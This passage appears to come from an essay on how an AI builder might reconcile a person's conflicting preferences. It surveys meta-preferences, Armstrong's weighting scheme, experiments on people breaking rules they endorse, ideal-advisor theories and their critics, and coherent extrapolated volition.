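Under the first form, Giang's values change, and he then jokes because he wants to. Under the second, he may end up joking this month, while he still thinks it's a waste of time. Like Frankfurt's doctor, he might want to have a preference without wanting anyone to act on it yet.

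The second form also depends on where the zero of Giang's second-order scale lies. If we add 5 to both numbers in the last column, his second-order preferences stay the same, but the weights become 0.4 and 0.6, so the serious month scores 7.6 and the mixed one 7.2. Asking him about lotteries over which values to have wouldn't tell us which zero to use.

Pettigrew rejects the solution for other reasons, one of which is that second-order utilities often change along with first-order ones. A woman who doesn't want children may be happy not to want them, and if she became a mother she might want children and be happy about that. Her two possible selves would then disagree at both levels. She could appeal to her third-order utilities, but those might change too. In Pettigrew's example of a third-order preference, someone wishes he valued Handel above *The X Factor* and hates himself for the snobbery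 of that wish. He thinks that preferences of any higher order are far-fetched. So the regress usually ends quickly in practice, but it ends because the person has no further preferences, which doesn't mean that the highest one settles the conflict.

Pettigrew also sees no principled reason why the higher-level preference should take priority. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C must give up one of these opinions, but it could be either. Giang could likewise make his attitudes agree by no longer wishing to be more frivolous. Pettigrew grants that reflection can help people find faults in their preferences, such as circularity. But if Giang's values are already rational, it is hard to say by what standard reflection would improve them, since he would judge the change differently by his old values than by his new ones.

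This is a good argument against giving meta-preferences automatic priority, but it doesn't show that a builder can ignore them. The builder has to decide how much Giang's taste for serious films should count, and his wish to be more like Gail shows how much he thinks it should.

### People who break rules they endorse

In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck studied what people do when they face such a conflict. They asked 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University, whether they wanted their choices to obey certain rules. A person who wants her choices to be transitive, for example, has a preference about the pattern of her own preferences.

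The rules were about lotteries with prizes of up to $30, shown on the screen as coloured circles. For each rule, participants could let it choose for them or choose for themselves, and their decision could affect how much money they received. They then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules.

| Rule | What it requires, roughly | Wanted the rule | Broke it, among those who wanted it |
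|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given prize | 90% | 85% |
| Consistency | Make the same choice every time | 85% | 46% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 43% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you choose A from A, B and C, choose A from A and B | 83% | 38% |
| Independence | If you choose A over B, keep that order when both are mixed equally with C | 83% | 75% |
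| Branch independence | If two lotteries share a part, swapping it for another shared part changes nothing | 82% | 24% |

The number and difficulty of the tests varied between rules, so the last column can't be used to rank the rules by how hard they are to follow. Wanting a rule didn't help people obey it. Those who wanted a rule broke it 30% of the time and those who didn't want it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% accepted these, so people weren't just agreeing to any rule they were shown.

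In the final part, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. For example, someone might accept the rule about irrelevant alternatives but pick a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a third lottery, then pick the 40% chance of $6 when offered only the first two. She could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The screen used neutral wording and had no default.

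Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. In another 37%, they left the conflict in place, still wanting to follow the rule but keeping choices that broke it. When people settled the conflict, they usually sided with the rule, as one would expect if meta-preferences had some authority. But they sometimes dropped the rule instead, as Pettigrew said they could.

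These percentages combine six quite different rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a more complicated rule even when someone points it out.

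The procedure may also persuade people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that such experiments all involve some "education" or "preaching". In a shorter online experiment on the independence rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They call this result only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that people who revise their choices have thought harder.

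A conflict over small lotteries is much less painful than addiction, so the percentages may not apply to addiction. The method is still useful. Instead of assuming that Anna's wish for self-control overrides her desire for cake in the evening, a builder could show her both preferences and let her change either one.

### Armstrong's weights and endorsements

Armstrong gives meta-preferences influence without letting them win automatically. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, the AI starts with statements that Anna might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" or "short-term values are less important". He calls these statements values, and the AI estimates two kinds of number for them:

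- A **weight** from 0 to 100 measures how strongly she accepts the value. If she has no opinion about it, the weight is 0.
- An **endorsement** from −1 to 1 measures how far one value approves or disapproves of a goal or of another value.

To find out how much a goal counts, the AI multiplies each value's weight by its endorsement of the goal and adds up the results. Wanting to be thin endorses the goal of slimness, and wanting to be fat endorses the opposite goal. Wanting not to care about one's weight only cancels the goal. Suppose Anna's wish to be slim has a weight of 40. If she also had a wish to be fat with a weight of 50, the total would be −10 and the AI would try to make her fatter. If she instead had a wish not to care with a weight of 50, the total would fall only to 0.

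Meta-preferences work by endorsing or rejecting other values, which changes their weights. Armstrong describes this step as follows. The AI puts all the values in some order and goes through them one at a time. Each value keeps its original weight, plus or minus the endorsements of the values before it in the order, and the result can't fall below zero. Written as a formula, this description becomes

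*W*′(*v*) = max(0, *W*(*v*) + Σ *W*′(*u*) × θ(*u*, *v*)),

where *W*(*v*) is the original weight of value *v*, *W*′(*v*) is its adjusted weight, θ(*u*, *v*) is how far value *u* endorses value *v*, and the sum covers every *u* that comes before *v*.

Suppose Anna's wish for evening cake has a weight of 60 and her wish to be slim has a weight of 40. She also believes, with a weight of 30, that short-term wishes should count for less. This meta-preference counts fully against the wish for cake, so its endorsement of that wish is −1, and it doesn't apply to the wish to be slim. If it comes first in the order, the wish for cake drops to 60 − 30 = 30, and slimness wins by 40 to 30. If the meta-preference had a weight of only 10, the wish for cake would drop to 50 and still win.

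The order in which values adjust one another's weights matters because values can refer to one another in a loop. Suppose Anna wants to live by her plans and also wants to be spontaneous, each wish has a weight of 30, and each rejects the other completely. Whichever comes first keeps its 30 and reduces the other to 0. In 2018, Armstrong proposed averaging the results over every possible order, which gives each wish 15. This also keeps the weights from growing without limit when values endorse each other. If Anna's two wishes endorsed each other completely, the first would stay at 30 and the second would rise to 60, so each would average 45. Armstrong also sets every value's endorsement of itself to zero, so that a value can't raise its own weight directly.

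A commenter suggested stacking values in levels instead, so that each level can endorse or reject only the level below, and seeing what happens as the number of levels grows. In Anna's case, the two wishes start at 30 and reduce each other to 0. At the next step nothing opposes them, so both return to 30, and they alternate forever. The commenter thought this might be an acceptable way to show that a person's values contradict each other, but the alternation wouldn't help a builder who needs a number. The method also has a problem with two wishes that endorse each other, because they would grow without limit.

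Averaging weakens meta-preferences even when there is no loop. In the cake example, Anna's meta-preference comes before her wish for cake in half of the possible orders and after it in the other half. The cake gets 30 in the first half and 60 in the second, so it averages 45, which is more than the 40 for slimness. A third-order preference that acts through a second-order one is weakened further. It affects a first-order preference only if all three come in the right order, which happens in one sixth of the possible orders. Armstrong says that this part of the mathematics contains no real insight, and a builder who adopted averaging would be making a substantive decision about how much self-criticism should count.

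His 2019 version avoids the dilution. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, and the AI starts at the top and works down, so slimness wins. A weak meta-preference still needn't override a strong preference. For example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override love for a particular person. But this version has no general method for preferences that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle, which Armstrong lists among its unsolved problems. Even ordinary preferences can refer to themselves. A wish for simple values is itself simple, so it could strengthen itself, and a wish for complex values is also simple, so it could undermine itself.

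People can also have preferences about how their preferences are combined. A philosopher might want to give extra weight to higher-order preferences, or to simple ones. Armstrong lets such wishes change the procedure, though he doubts that many people have strong opinions about it. He suspects that those who do mostly want to help some particular goal. Wishes about the finished function are harder to include. Some people who believe that we should maximise total well-being would strongly prefer a function that contained nothing else to one that was 99.99% total well-being and 0.01% something else, but a weighted sum of everything a person wants will almost always include something else.

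A commenter on Armstrong's *A theory of human values* objected that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may prevent some harm, for example when a kind person has adopted a cruel ideology. But the designer then has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them may disagree.

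### Meta-preferences with conditions

Armstrong thinks of most meta-preferences as conditional. A person might want to accept a philosophical position if someone gives her a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. She might even want to keep believing something despite strong evidence against it, unless most of her friends stop believing it. Whether we call a preference conditional depends partly on when we apply the facts. For example, "I love chocolate" and "I love delicious things, and I find chocolate delicious" mean much the same thing.

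The wish to follow one's whims is conditional in this way, because it gives weight to whatever Anna feels like at the time. That helps when she has wrongly predicted which fruit she will want, but at nine in the evening the same wish favors eating the cake. If asked, most people would probably limit the wish to choices like films and fruit, and exclude diets and where to live. The builder could find Anna's limits by asking her about a few examples, which is easier than asking her for a general principle.

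Conditional preferences can also allow the long persuasion that Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals rule out. Suppose Anna wants to believe any theory that would convince her, however long the explanation. To apply this preference, the AI has to work out what she would believe after hours of argument, so the limit on questioning no longer protects her. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate her, could meet its condition. He would also give more weight to conditions that fit a consistent picture of who she is or wants to be.

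He suggests that the wish to believe whatever is convincing might cancel itself out, because many incompatible theories can sound convincing. If the best case for living abroad would convince Anna and so would the best case for staying at home, her wish supports both equally. But this works only if the opposing cases are about equally persuasive, and a skilled speaker can make a bad theory more persuasive than a good one. Anna probably wants to believe what is true, rather than whatever convinces her, and trusts that being convinced is a sign of truth. A builder who recorded that wish instead would have less reason to let persuasion decide, but would need a way to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

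### The two philosophers

All this assumes that the person already has a meta-preference. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines someone whose long-term preference is not to live beyond a hundred, but who each year wants to live until the next. If her yearly preference always prevails, she will live as long as anyone can keep her alive.

Suppose a person has no settled view about whether her short-term or long-term preferences should win, and she is about to meet one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long would persuade her to follow her long-term preferences, and Paul Kurtz would persuade her to follow her short-term ones. She will permanently adopt the view of whichever one she meets first. An AI that arranges her appointments has to decide which one that is, so it can't avoid choosing the meta-preference that it is then supposed to follow.

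Armstrong's own 2018 method doesn't solve this. It averages over the futures in which the person forms an opinion naturally, and the two meetings are equally natural. Suppose her two wishes start with weights of 50 each, and each philosopher would give her a meta-preference that takes 30 from the wish he opposes. After meeting Long, her wish to die by a hundred has a weight of 50 and her wish for another year has 20. After meeting Kurtz, the weights are reversed. If the two meetings are equally likely, each wish averages 35, so the AI still has a tie between them.

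The AI could choose which philosopher to send her to for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as which one lives nearer. That would stop it from picking the meta-preference that is easiest to satisfy, but the result, on which her life depends, would be just as accidental.

The example is artificial in that most people who have heard one philosopher can still learn from another, and a person who had talked to both might reach a view that didn't depend on which one she heard first. Her two preferences also agree about almost everything until she is ninety-nine, so she has decades to form her own view. But the AI must assign a utility to her living to a hundred and one as soon as it has a complete utility function, even if she is only forty. In a case like hers, it would be better to leave that utility undecided for as long as possible.

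The objection has less force when a meta-preference is already firm. The unwilling addict doesn't need to meet anyone to know that he doesn't want to act on his craving. So meta-preferences can settle some conflicts, but they are least reliable when a person has never thought about the matter, and those are the cases where a builder most needs help.

### Repeated revision

Even a firm meta-preference can cause trouble if the AI applies it more than once. Giang wants to value seriousness slightly less than he does now. He might mean that he wants to be like Gail, in which case his wish will disappear once he is. Or he might always want to value it slightly less than he does at the time. In that case, if each revision reduced his attachment to seriousness by a tenth, he would have less than a tenth of it left after 22 revisions. He would have approved of each step, though he never asked to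 end up caring so little about seriousness.

Steiner compares this process to water running downhill. The water may stop at a nearby lake, which represents a person who is still recognisably herself, with somewhat better and more consistent preferences. Or it may run into the Mississippi and out to the ocean, which represents people who began with very different values all ending up with the same ones, so the result contains little of what any of them cared about.

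The comparison suggests that the AI should stay near the person's starting point, but distance is hard to measure. Steiner points out that people sometimes change suddenly, and that one change can have unexpected effects on the next. Reading a textbook might make someone more capable and also alter, in some unrelated way, what she wants to become. If she reaches the ocean in a single jump she chose herself, we could call the distance short because she took only one step, or long because so little of her is left. Steiner was reluctant to accept the first answer when a questioner suggested it.

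It is just as hard to say where a long series of small steps goes wrong. A commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong CEVed to death*, a post about this kind of drift, imagines showing an AI a series of revisions that ends badly and telling it never to do that. The AI asks which step was the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. The person can't answer, so he asks the AI to make him cleverer. The AI agrees, and asks him for a general rule for identifying safe upgrades.

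A builder could avoid that question by applying Anna's meta-preferences only once, as they are at time *t*, without asking the revised Anna what she would change next. Armstrong's top-down procedure already goes through her preferences only once. Giang would then move towards Gail's values and stop. Someone who wanted above all to keep growing would get only the first step, and could reasonably complain that the AI had ignored the rest of her wish.

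## What a better-informed self would prefer

People who wish they had better preferences often mean that they wish they knew more. A builder could therefore work out what Anna would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them carefully, instead of asking her which of her present preferences should win. The builder would probably follow the generous preference she has after an afternoon of thinking about poverty rather than her first reaction to a stranger who asks for a donation, because by then she has more of the facts in mind.

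### Two versions of the view

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Richard Brandt developed a modern version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He would test a desire by having the person call the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and see whether the desire survived. Applied to Anna, his version is roughly this:

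- X is good for Anna if and only if she would want X for herself if she were fully informed.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) explains why many philosophers moved away from this version. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person would already know and so would have no desire to look it up.

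Peter Railton avoided the problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser:

- X is good for Anna if and only if a fully informed Anna, who made no mistakes in reasoning, would want the actual Anna to want X in her actual situation.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if the informed Lonnie wasn't thirsty himself. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls theories that rely on what an informed self would want for the actual self "Ideal Advisor" views.

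Brandt and Railton were describing what is good for a person, which can differ from what she wants. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith would rather have a benefactor raise by 5% the chance of a utopia he will never see than send him on a luxury cruise, although the cruise might do more for his own welfare. A builder who wants to represent Anna's preferences can still use the adviser, and ask which outcomes the adviser would want the actual Anna to aim for, whoever benefits.

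### Which conflicts information removes

The view works best when a preference rests on a false belief. If Anna reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water, an informed Anna would want her to leave it alone. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. Information can also create a preference. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, even if he would love it.

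A builder could avoid all this by listing things that are good for everybody. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains the appeal of starting from the person instead. If Anna's good had no connection with her own motivations, she could ask why she should take any interest in it. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the goals we use to judge a person's life mustn't be completely alien to her own. The informed Anna therefore has to know much more than Anna does but still care about things Anna can recognise as hers.

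No amount of information would resolve most of Anna's conflicts. She already knows how cake affects her weight. Her preferences about where to live differ between twenty and forty, even when she knows the same facts at both ages.

Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whom idealisation is supposed to correct, and thinks only one, Alfred, is making a straightforward factual mistake. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these opinions, and the facts don't determine which. Denny knows that $10,000 could save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano with it. If he imagined those lives more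 vividly, he would donate the money.

Denny's case resembles Anna's afternoon, but the result may depend on what he vividly imagines. He might also want the piano more if he spent an hour imagining himself playing it, so a builder who lets him imagine only the lives has already decided which preference should win.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. His main argument goes roughly as follows.

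1. If the informed Anna's preferences determine which life is best for the actual Anna, she must be able to judge all the lives that Anna could lead.
2. She can't judge some of those lives properly unless she knows what they are like from the inside, and descriptions don't give her that knowledge.
3. So she has to experience them, and then compare them all from a single point of view.
4. If she lives them one after another and remembers each, the earlier lives change her experience of the later ones.
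5. If she forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end, the person who remembers the lives may be too different from the people who lived them to judge them properly.
6. So there is no single point of view from which she can compare all the lives.

An Amish life shows why the fourth step is plausible. For many Amish people, part of what it is like to be Amish is never having lived any other way. Anna can't find out what that is like if she joins them after twenty years as a banker in Singapore. Her verdict may also depend on the order in which she tries the lives, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

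Forgetting solves this problem, because she starts every life fresh. But when all the memories return, she has to judge the Amish life while remembering the banker's, and remembering contentment that depended on ignorance isn't the same as feeling it. Sobel adds that the shock of recovering so many lives might drive her insane. The builder could require an adviser who stays sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to Anna would.

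Rosati's objection concerns personality as well as memory. A shy person and an outgoing one experience the same party differently, so an adviser must be capable of both reactions to appreciate both lives. But she must have some particular temperament when she compares the two lives, and it will favour one of them. If the builder changes the adviser's temperament to avoid this, Anna can reasonably ask why this stranger's advice should matter to her.

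Sobel also argues that an informed Anna at thirty and an informed Anna at fifty might give different advice, so idealising her doesn't remove the problem of choosing between her selves. He adds that an adviser accustomed to perfect knowledge might regard Anna's ordinary life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead.

### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

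In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and rejects the premise that the informed judge must never be wrong, because any method of judging lives can go wrong somewhere and requiring perfection would rule out every ethical theory. Stephen Campbell similarly proposed in 2006 that the informed self compare lives two at a time, with a points system to handle ties and circular preferences. The ranking would be only roughly accurate, as our comparisons of ice-cream flavours are.

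Anton Tupa disputed the second premise. He doubted that knowing what a life is like from the inside is important for evaluating it, and thought that an informed self could judge a life from true statements about it. His view is too strong for lives that people value mainly for their experiences, but it is more plausible for Chinara, who wants her novel to exist and can judge that outcome without knowing how finishing it will feel.

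A theory could also require less than full information. But its defenders would then need a way to decide how much is enough, and the deeper part of Sobel's objection would remain. Murphy (1999) quotes his claim that the limitations these theories remove help to shape our capacity to value things. Anna treasures an evening with her parents partly because she can't have unlimited evenings with them. An adviser who had experienced thousands of such evenings might not see the appeal.

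For a builder, these replies weaken the argument more than they do for a philosopher trying to define what is good for a person. The builder can ask what Anna would prefer if she knew three or four specific things she is wrong about, which doesn't require her to have lived every possible life. The objections still matter when she faces an experience she can't know beforehand, such as parenthood. In that case, the builder can't treat a mother's verdict as simply Anna's verdict with more information.

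### One true utility function

David Enoch raised a different objection in 2005, questioning why we should idealise preferences at all. We check a watch's battery before trusting it because the watch is supposed to show a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no such reason to check the battery. In most theories that appeal to an informed self, her preferences are supposed to determine what is good for her, so it is unclear why we should improve them first.

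One answer is that preferences do track something independent. Pettigrew examines this proposal under the name of the One True Utility Solution. It assumes that there is one objectively correct utility function, and that a person's own utilities are her best estimates of it. Blandine stopped wanting to be a musician, on this view, because she changed her mind about how valuable a musician's life is. If she isn't sure which of several functions *V*₁, *V*₂, … is the correct one, her own utility for an outcome *a* is

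*U*(*a*) = Σᵢ *P*(*V*ᵢ is correct) × *V*ᵢ(*a*).

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She is indifferent now, but she knows that by thirty she will have a strong opinion, which could be for or against. Suppose two utility functions are candidates for the correct one, and they differ only in the utility they assign to life as a soldier.

| | Soldier | Civilian |
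|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 9 | 5 |
| Second candidate | 1 | 5 |
| Effie now, who thinks each equally likely to be correct | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she is 90% sure of the first | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she is 90% sure of the second | 1.8 | 5 |

Effie thinks her two possible later selves are equally likely, whatever she decides about the army. Her present value for being a soldier is 5, the average of their values, 8.2 and 1.8. Her present utilities already take her later ones into account, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

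This works because Effie satisfies the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of her possible later confidence levels, weighted by their probability. The principle isn't always reasonable. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but he has no reason to believe it now. We should therefore defer to later opinions only when we expect to form them rationally. If Fernando thinks he will come to prefer his children over charity through irrational drift, he can ignore that future preference and sign up to the charity scheme.

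His partner Franklin is in a harder position. Franklin now thinks giving to health charities is more valuable than giving to educational ones, but he knows he will think the reverse when he retires, and he considers both opinions reasonable. How far he should move towards his later opinion depends on how reliable he thinks it is.

Pettigrew illustrates this with a room of ten people who judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine people are right and one is wrong, and nobody can predict who that will be. If you judge a claim to be true, you should be 90% confident that it is. You then ask one of the others at random, and she disagrees. If you are right, only one of the other nine disagrees with you, so the chance of picking her was 1/9. If you are wrong, all nine disagree. Since 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, you are now equally likely to be right or wrong, and your confidence should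 fall to 50%. If she had agreed with you, it should have risen to 100%.

If there were one true utility function, a builder could treat Anna's selves as witnesses in this way and wouldn't have to be fair to them. No self could complain that the builder had ignored her values, because they would all be trying to discover the same thing.

Pettigrew rejects the proposal because it needs too many objective facts. He grants that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger. But the proposal also needs facts about whether conformity is better than self-direction, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better in each case. It is hard to believe that all of these facts exist.

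His objection still allows us to treat some changes as discoveries, as Cheragh's higher literary standards may be. But a builder can't rely on people to tell which of their own changes are discoveries. Pettigrew notes that many new parents say they have learned the importance of family, and people whose values changed in the opposite direction might also say they had learned something.

### Choosing how to idealise

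If no independent fact determines which preferences are correct, a builder who wants to follow the preferences of an informed Anna has to choose the procedure by which she becomes informed. Carlsmith considers three ways of making that choice and finds serious problems with each.

The first approach is to rely on the facts alone and give Anna complete information. A mind that could hold that much would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that bounce between tiny machines. This version can't explain why the patterns matter, except to say that they are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Carlsmith would be content with a world of happy puppies. He would agree with the galaxy-sized mind if he became it, but that doesn't show its preferences are the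 right ones for him now.

Even complete information may not give Anna a single set of preferences. Two informed Annas who read the same books in different orders could end up with different values, as people often do. Carlsmith also imagines a novel with no falsehoods that regularly turns altruists into egoists. Before reading it, Anna would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would say it had improved her understanding. The builder has to decide whether the informed Anna has read it, and no further fact about the novel will settle that.

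The second option is to use the procedure that Anna endorses. But she may never have thought about the question, or may be torn between several answers. Her choice today might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather or what she had for breakfast. This option also leaves no way to correct her views about procedures. Someone might endorse a procedure that locks in her present beliefs before she has learned much, and most people would call that a mistake.

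We might therefore ask which procedure Anna would endorse if she were better informed. This third option is circular, because we need a procedure to find the better-informed Anna. Requiring a procedure to produce someone who approves of it is too weak a test. If somebody brainwashed Anna into caring only about paperclips, she might well approve of the brainwashing because it led her to pursue paperclips. Extra checks don't solve the problem either. If ten copies of Anna think for a thousand years and inspect one another's reasoning, we still have to justify choosing ten copies rather than a hundred, or a thousand years rather than a million.

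Carlsmith thinks the different procedures might still converge on similar preferences, and that even partial agreement would be useful. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend his life eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake even if his informed selves disagreed about much else.

If Anna already cares deeply about something, she could lose it by deferring to a procedure whose result is arbitrary. Someone might still argue that she should defer, because she gains by following the procedures if they converge, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other and she loses nothing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this argument holds only for a person with no firm values.

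Carlsmith ends up treating his idealised selves as advisers, and thinks he has to decide how far to trust each one. Horne (2022) also starts from the problem that ideal selves can disagree. He considers one solution modelled on democracy and another on trusteeship, then concludes that the actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self has authority. This seems to return the decision to the uninformed Anna, whose ignorance was the reason for seeking advice. But choosing an adviser often takes less knowledge than answering the question oneself. For example, a patient can sensibly choose a doctor without knowing which drug to take.

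### Extrapolated volition for one person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He meant the proposal for humanity as a whole, but many of his examples concern one man, Fred, and his rules can also apply to a single person.

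Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article describes how an AI might calculate Fred's volition. It would first build a model that accurately predicts Fred's choices, including his mistaken choice of box A. It would then separate Fred's aims from his beliefs, replace the beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again to get box B. Separating aims from beliefs is the difficult step because an accurate model of a human mind would be very messy. Armstrong and his co-author also showed that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of aims and beliefs.

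The extrapolation changes more than what people know. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, also imagines people who can consider all the arguments, know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others, but in fact he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so an AI that predicts this would leave the murder out of his volition.

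Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If Anna has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate, her volition is spread.
- **Muddle** is how far the result contradicts itself. If she would reject a banana when she had one and complain when she didn't, her volition is muddled.
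- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, and at a long distance she would find the explanation incomprehensible.

When extrapolations of a person's preferences diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for the person to decide. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

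The AI should also be more willing to accept a "no" from distant selves than a "yes". Yudkowsky supposes that our unimaginably distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not justify filling our lives with cheesecake now. If half of Anna's extrapolated selves preferred to live abroad and half near her parents, the AI shouldn't push her either way. But if nearly all of them would regret giving up her only chance to move abroad later, the AI should take that into account.

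This is a cautious way to deal with several possible procedures, because the AI acts confidently only where they agree. But waiting isn't always neutral. If Anna's parents are old, every year the AI leaves the question open is one fewer she can spend near them.

Muehlhauser and Williamson ask whether extrapolation can work for one person despite Sobel's objections. They point out that Yudkowsky wants a method by which an AI can find out what Fred values, accurately enough to produce a good future, rather than a definition of what is good for Fred. The method could therefore still work if its answer is slightly wrong or incomplete.

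One possible model is inspired by Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. An AI simulates many versions of Anna, which start at different times in her life and develop along different paths. Some of them join a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. No version has to live every life, so none has to forget anything or recover thousands of memories. Disagreement between the versions is no longer an objection either, because the parliament has a way to reach decisions.

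The answer to the memory problem is good, but the answer to disagreement is weaker. If sixty of a hundred members come from paths on which Anna stayed near her parents, the preference for staying starts with a majority, so the builder has set the weights by choosing the members. Trading helps somewhat, since members who care most about where Anna lives can offer concessions on other matters, but the votes they hold limit what they can offer.

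Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge other problems. No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge the ones it hasn't lived. If most of Anna's possible lives would drive her insane, most of the randomly selected voters would be insane. The simulated members might also be conscious beings to whom the builder has obligations.

One remaining worry is that an idealised Anna might think the real Anna better off dead. A commenter suggested that this judgement could come from a general tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. The idealised Anna may see ordinary life as a terrible loss because she compares it with her own. If so, the AI should first convert her reactions into judgements of the outcomes that don't depend on her starting point.

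The order of the steps also matters. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder they are to reconcile. One reader proposed combining the wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. For Anna, this would mean finding a compromise between her present preferences and then asking how that compromise would develop. There would be less disagreement to resolve, but a wish based on a false belief would influence the compromise before anyone corrected the belief.

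### Correcting errors without improving the person

Armstrong would correct a person's factual errors but make few other corrections. In his research agenda, he describes someone who wants to date a particular person because they think the relationship would bring them happiness and respect. The AI records happiness and respect as what they want, and steers them away from the relationship if it would bring neither.

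He doesn't try to produce a wiser or kinder version of the person. If Anna is selfish at time *t* and doesn't want to change, her utility function will be selfish, even if a year of reading and travel would have made her generous. If she wants to be more generous, that wish is one of her meta-preferences and can change the result. But his limit on questioning excludes opinions she would reach only after a long series of arguments.

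This keeps the function close to someone Anna would recognise, and the builder doesn't have to choose between a galaxy-sized mind and a parliament. But the AI has to know why she keeps her money. If she falsely believes that charities waste every donation, correcting that belief might be enough to make her give. If she knows what her money could do but seldom thinks about it, she has made no factual error, and Armstrong's method would count her afternoon of reflection only as far as it affects her preferences around *t*.

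A drawback of such an AI is that it would preserve faults Anna herself would reject if she thought for longer. But an AI that improved her would need a standard of improvement. If that standard came from the builder, the resulting function might describe a better person than Anna while representing her less accurately.

### The inner rational agent

Economists also have to decide which preferences to count when people's decisions are inconsistent. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein described bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Many behavioural economists therefore treat a choice as a consistent underlying preference plus an error. If they can identify the error, they can subtract it to recover what the person really wants.

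Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences when the person makes a decision. Psychologists' extensive evidence about the mental processes that produce our choices gives no reason to suppose that such an agent exists.

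In their example, a cafeteria customer named Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They then imagine someone just like Joe but with perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He knows what is on offer and how the display affects him, but he might still feel more like eating cake when it is in front of him. Removing Joe's limitations doesn't give him a reason to ignore that feeling, and it doesn't determine whether he should prefer cake or fruit overall.

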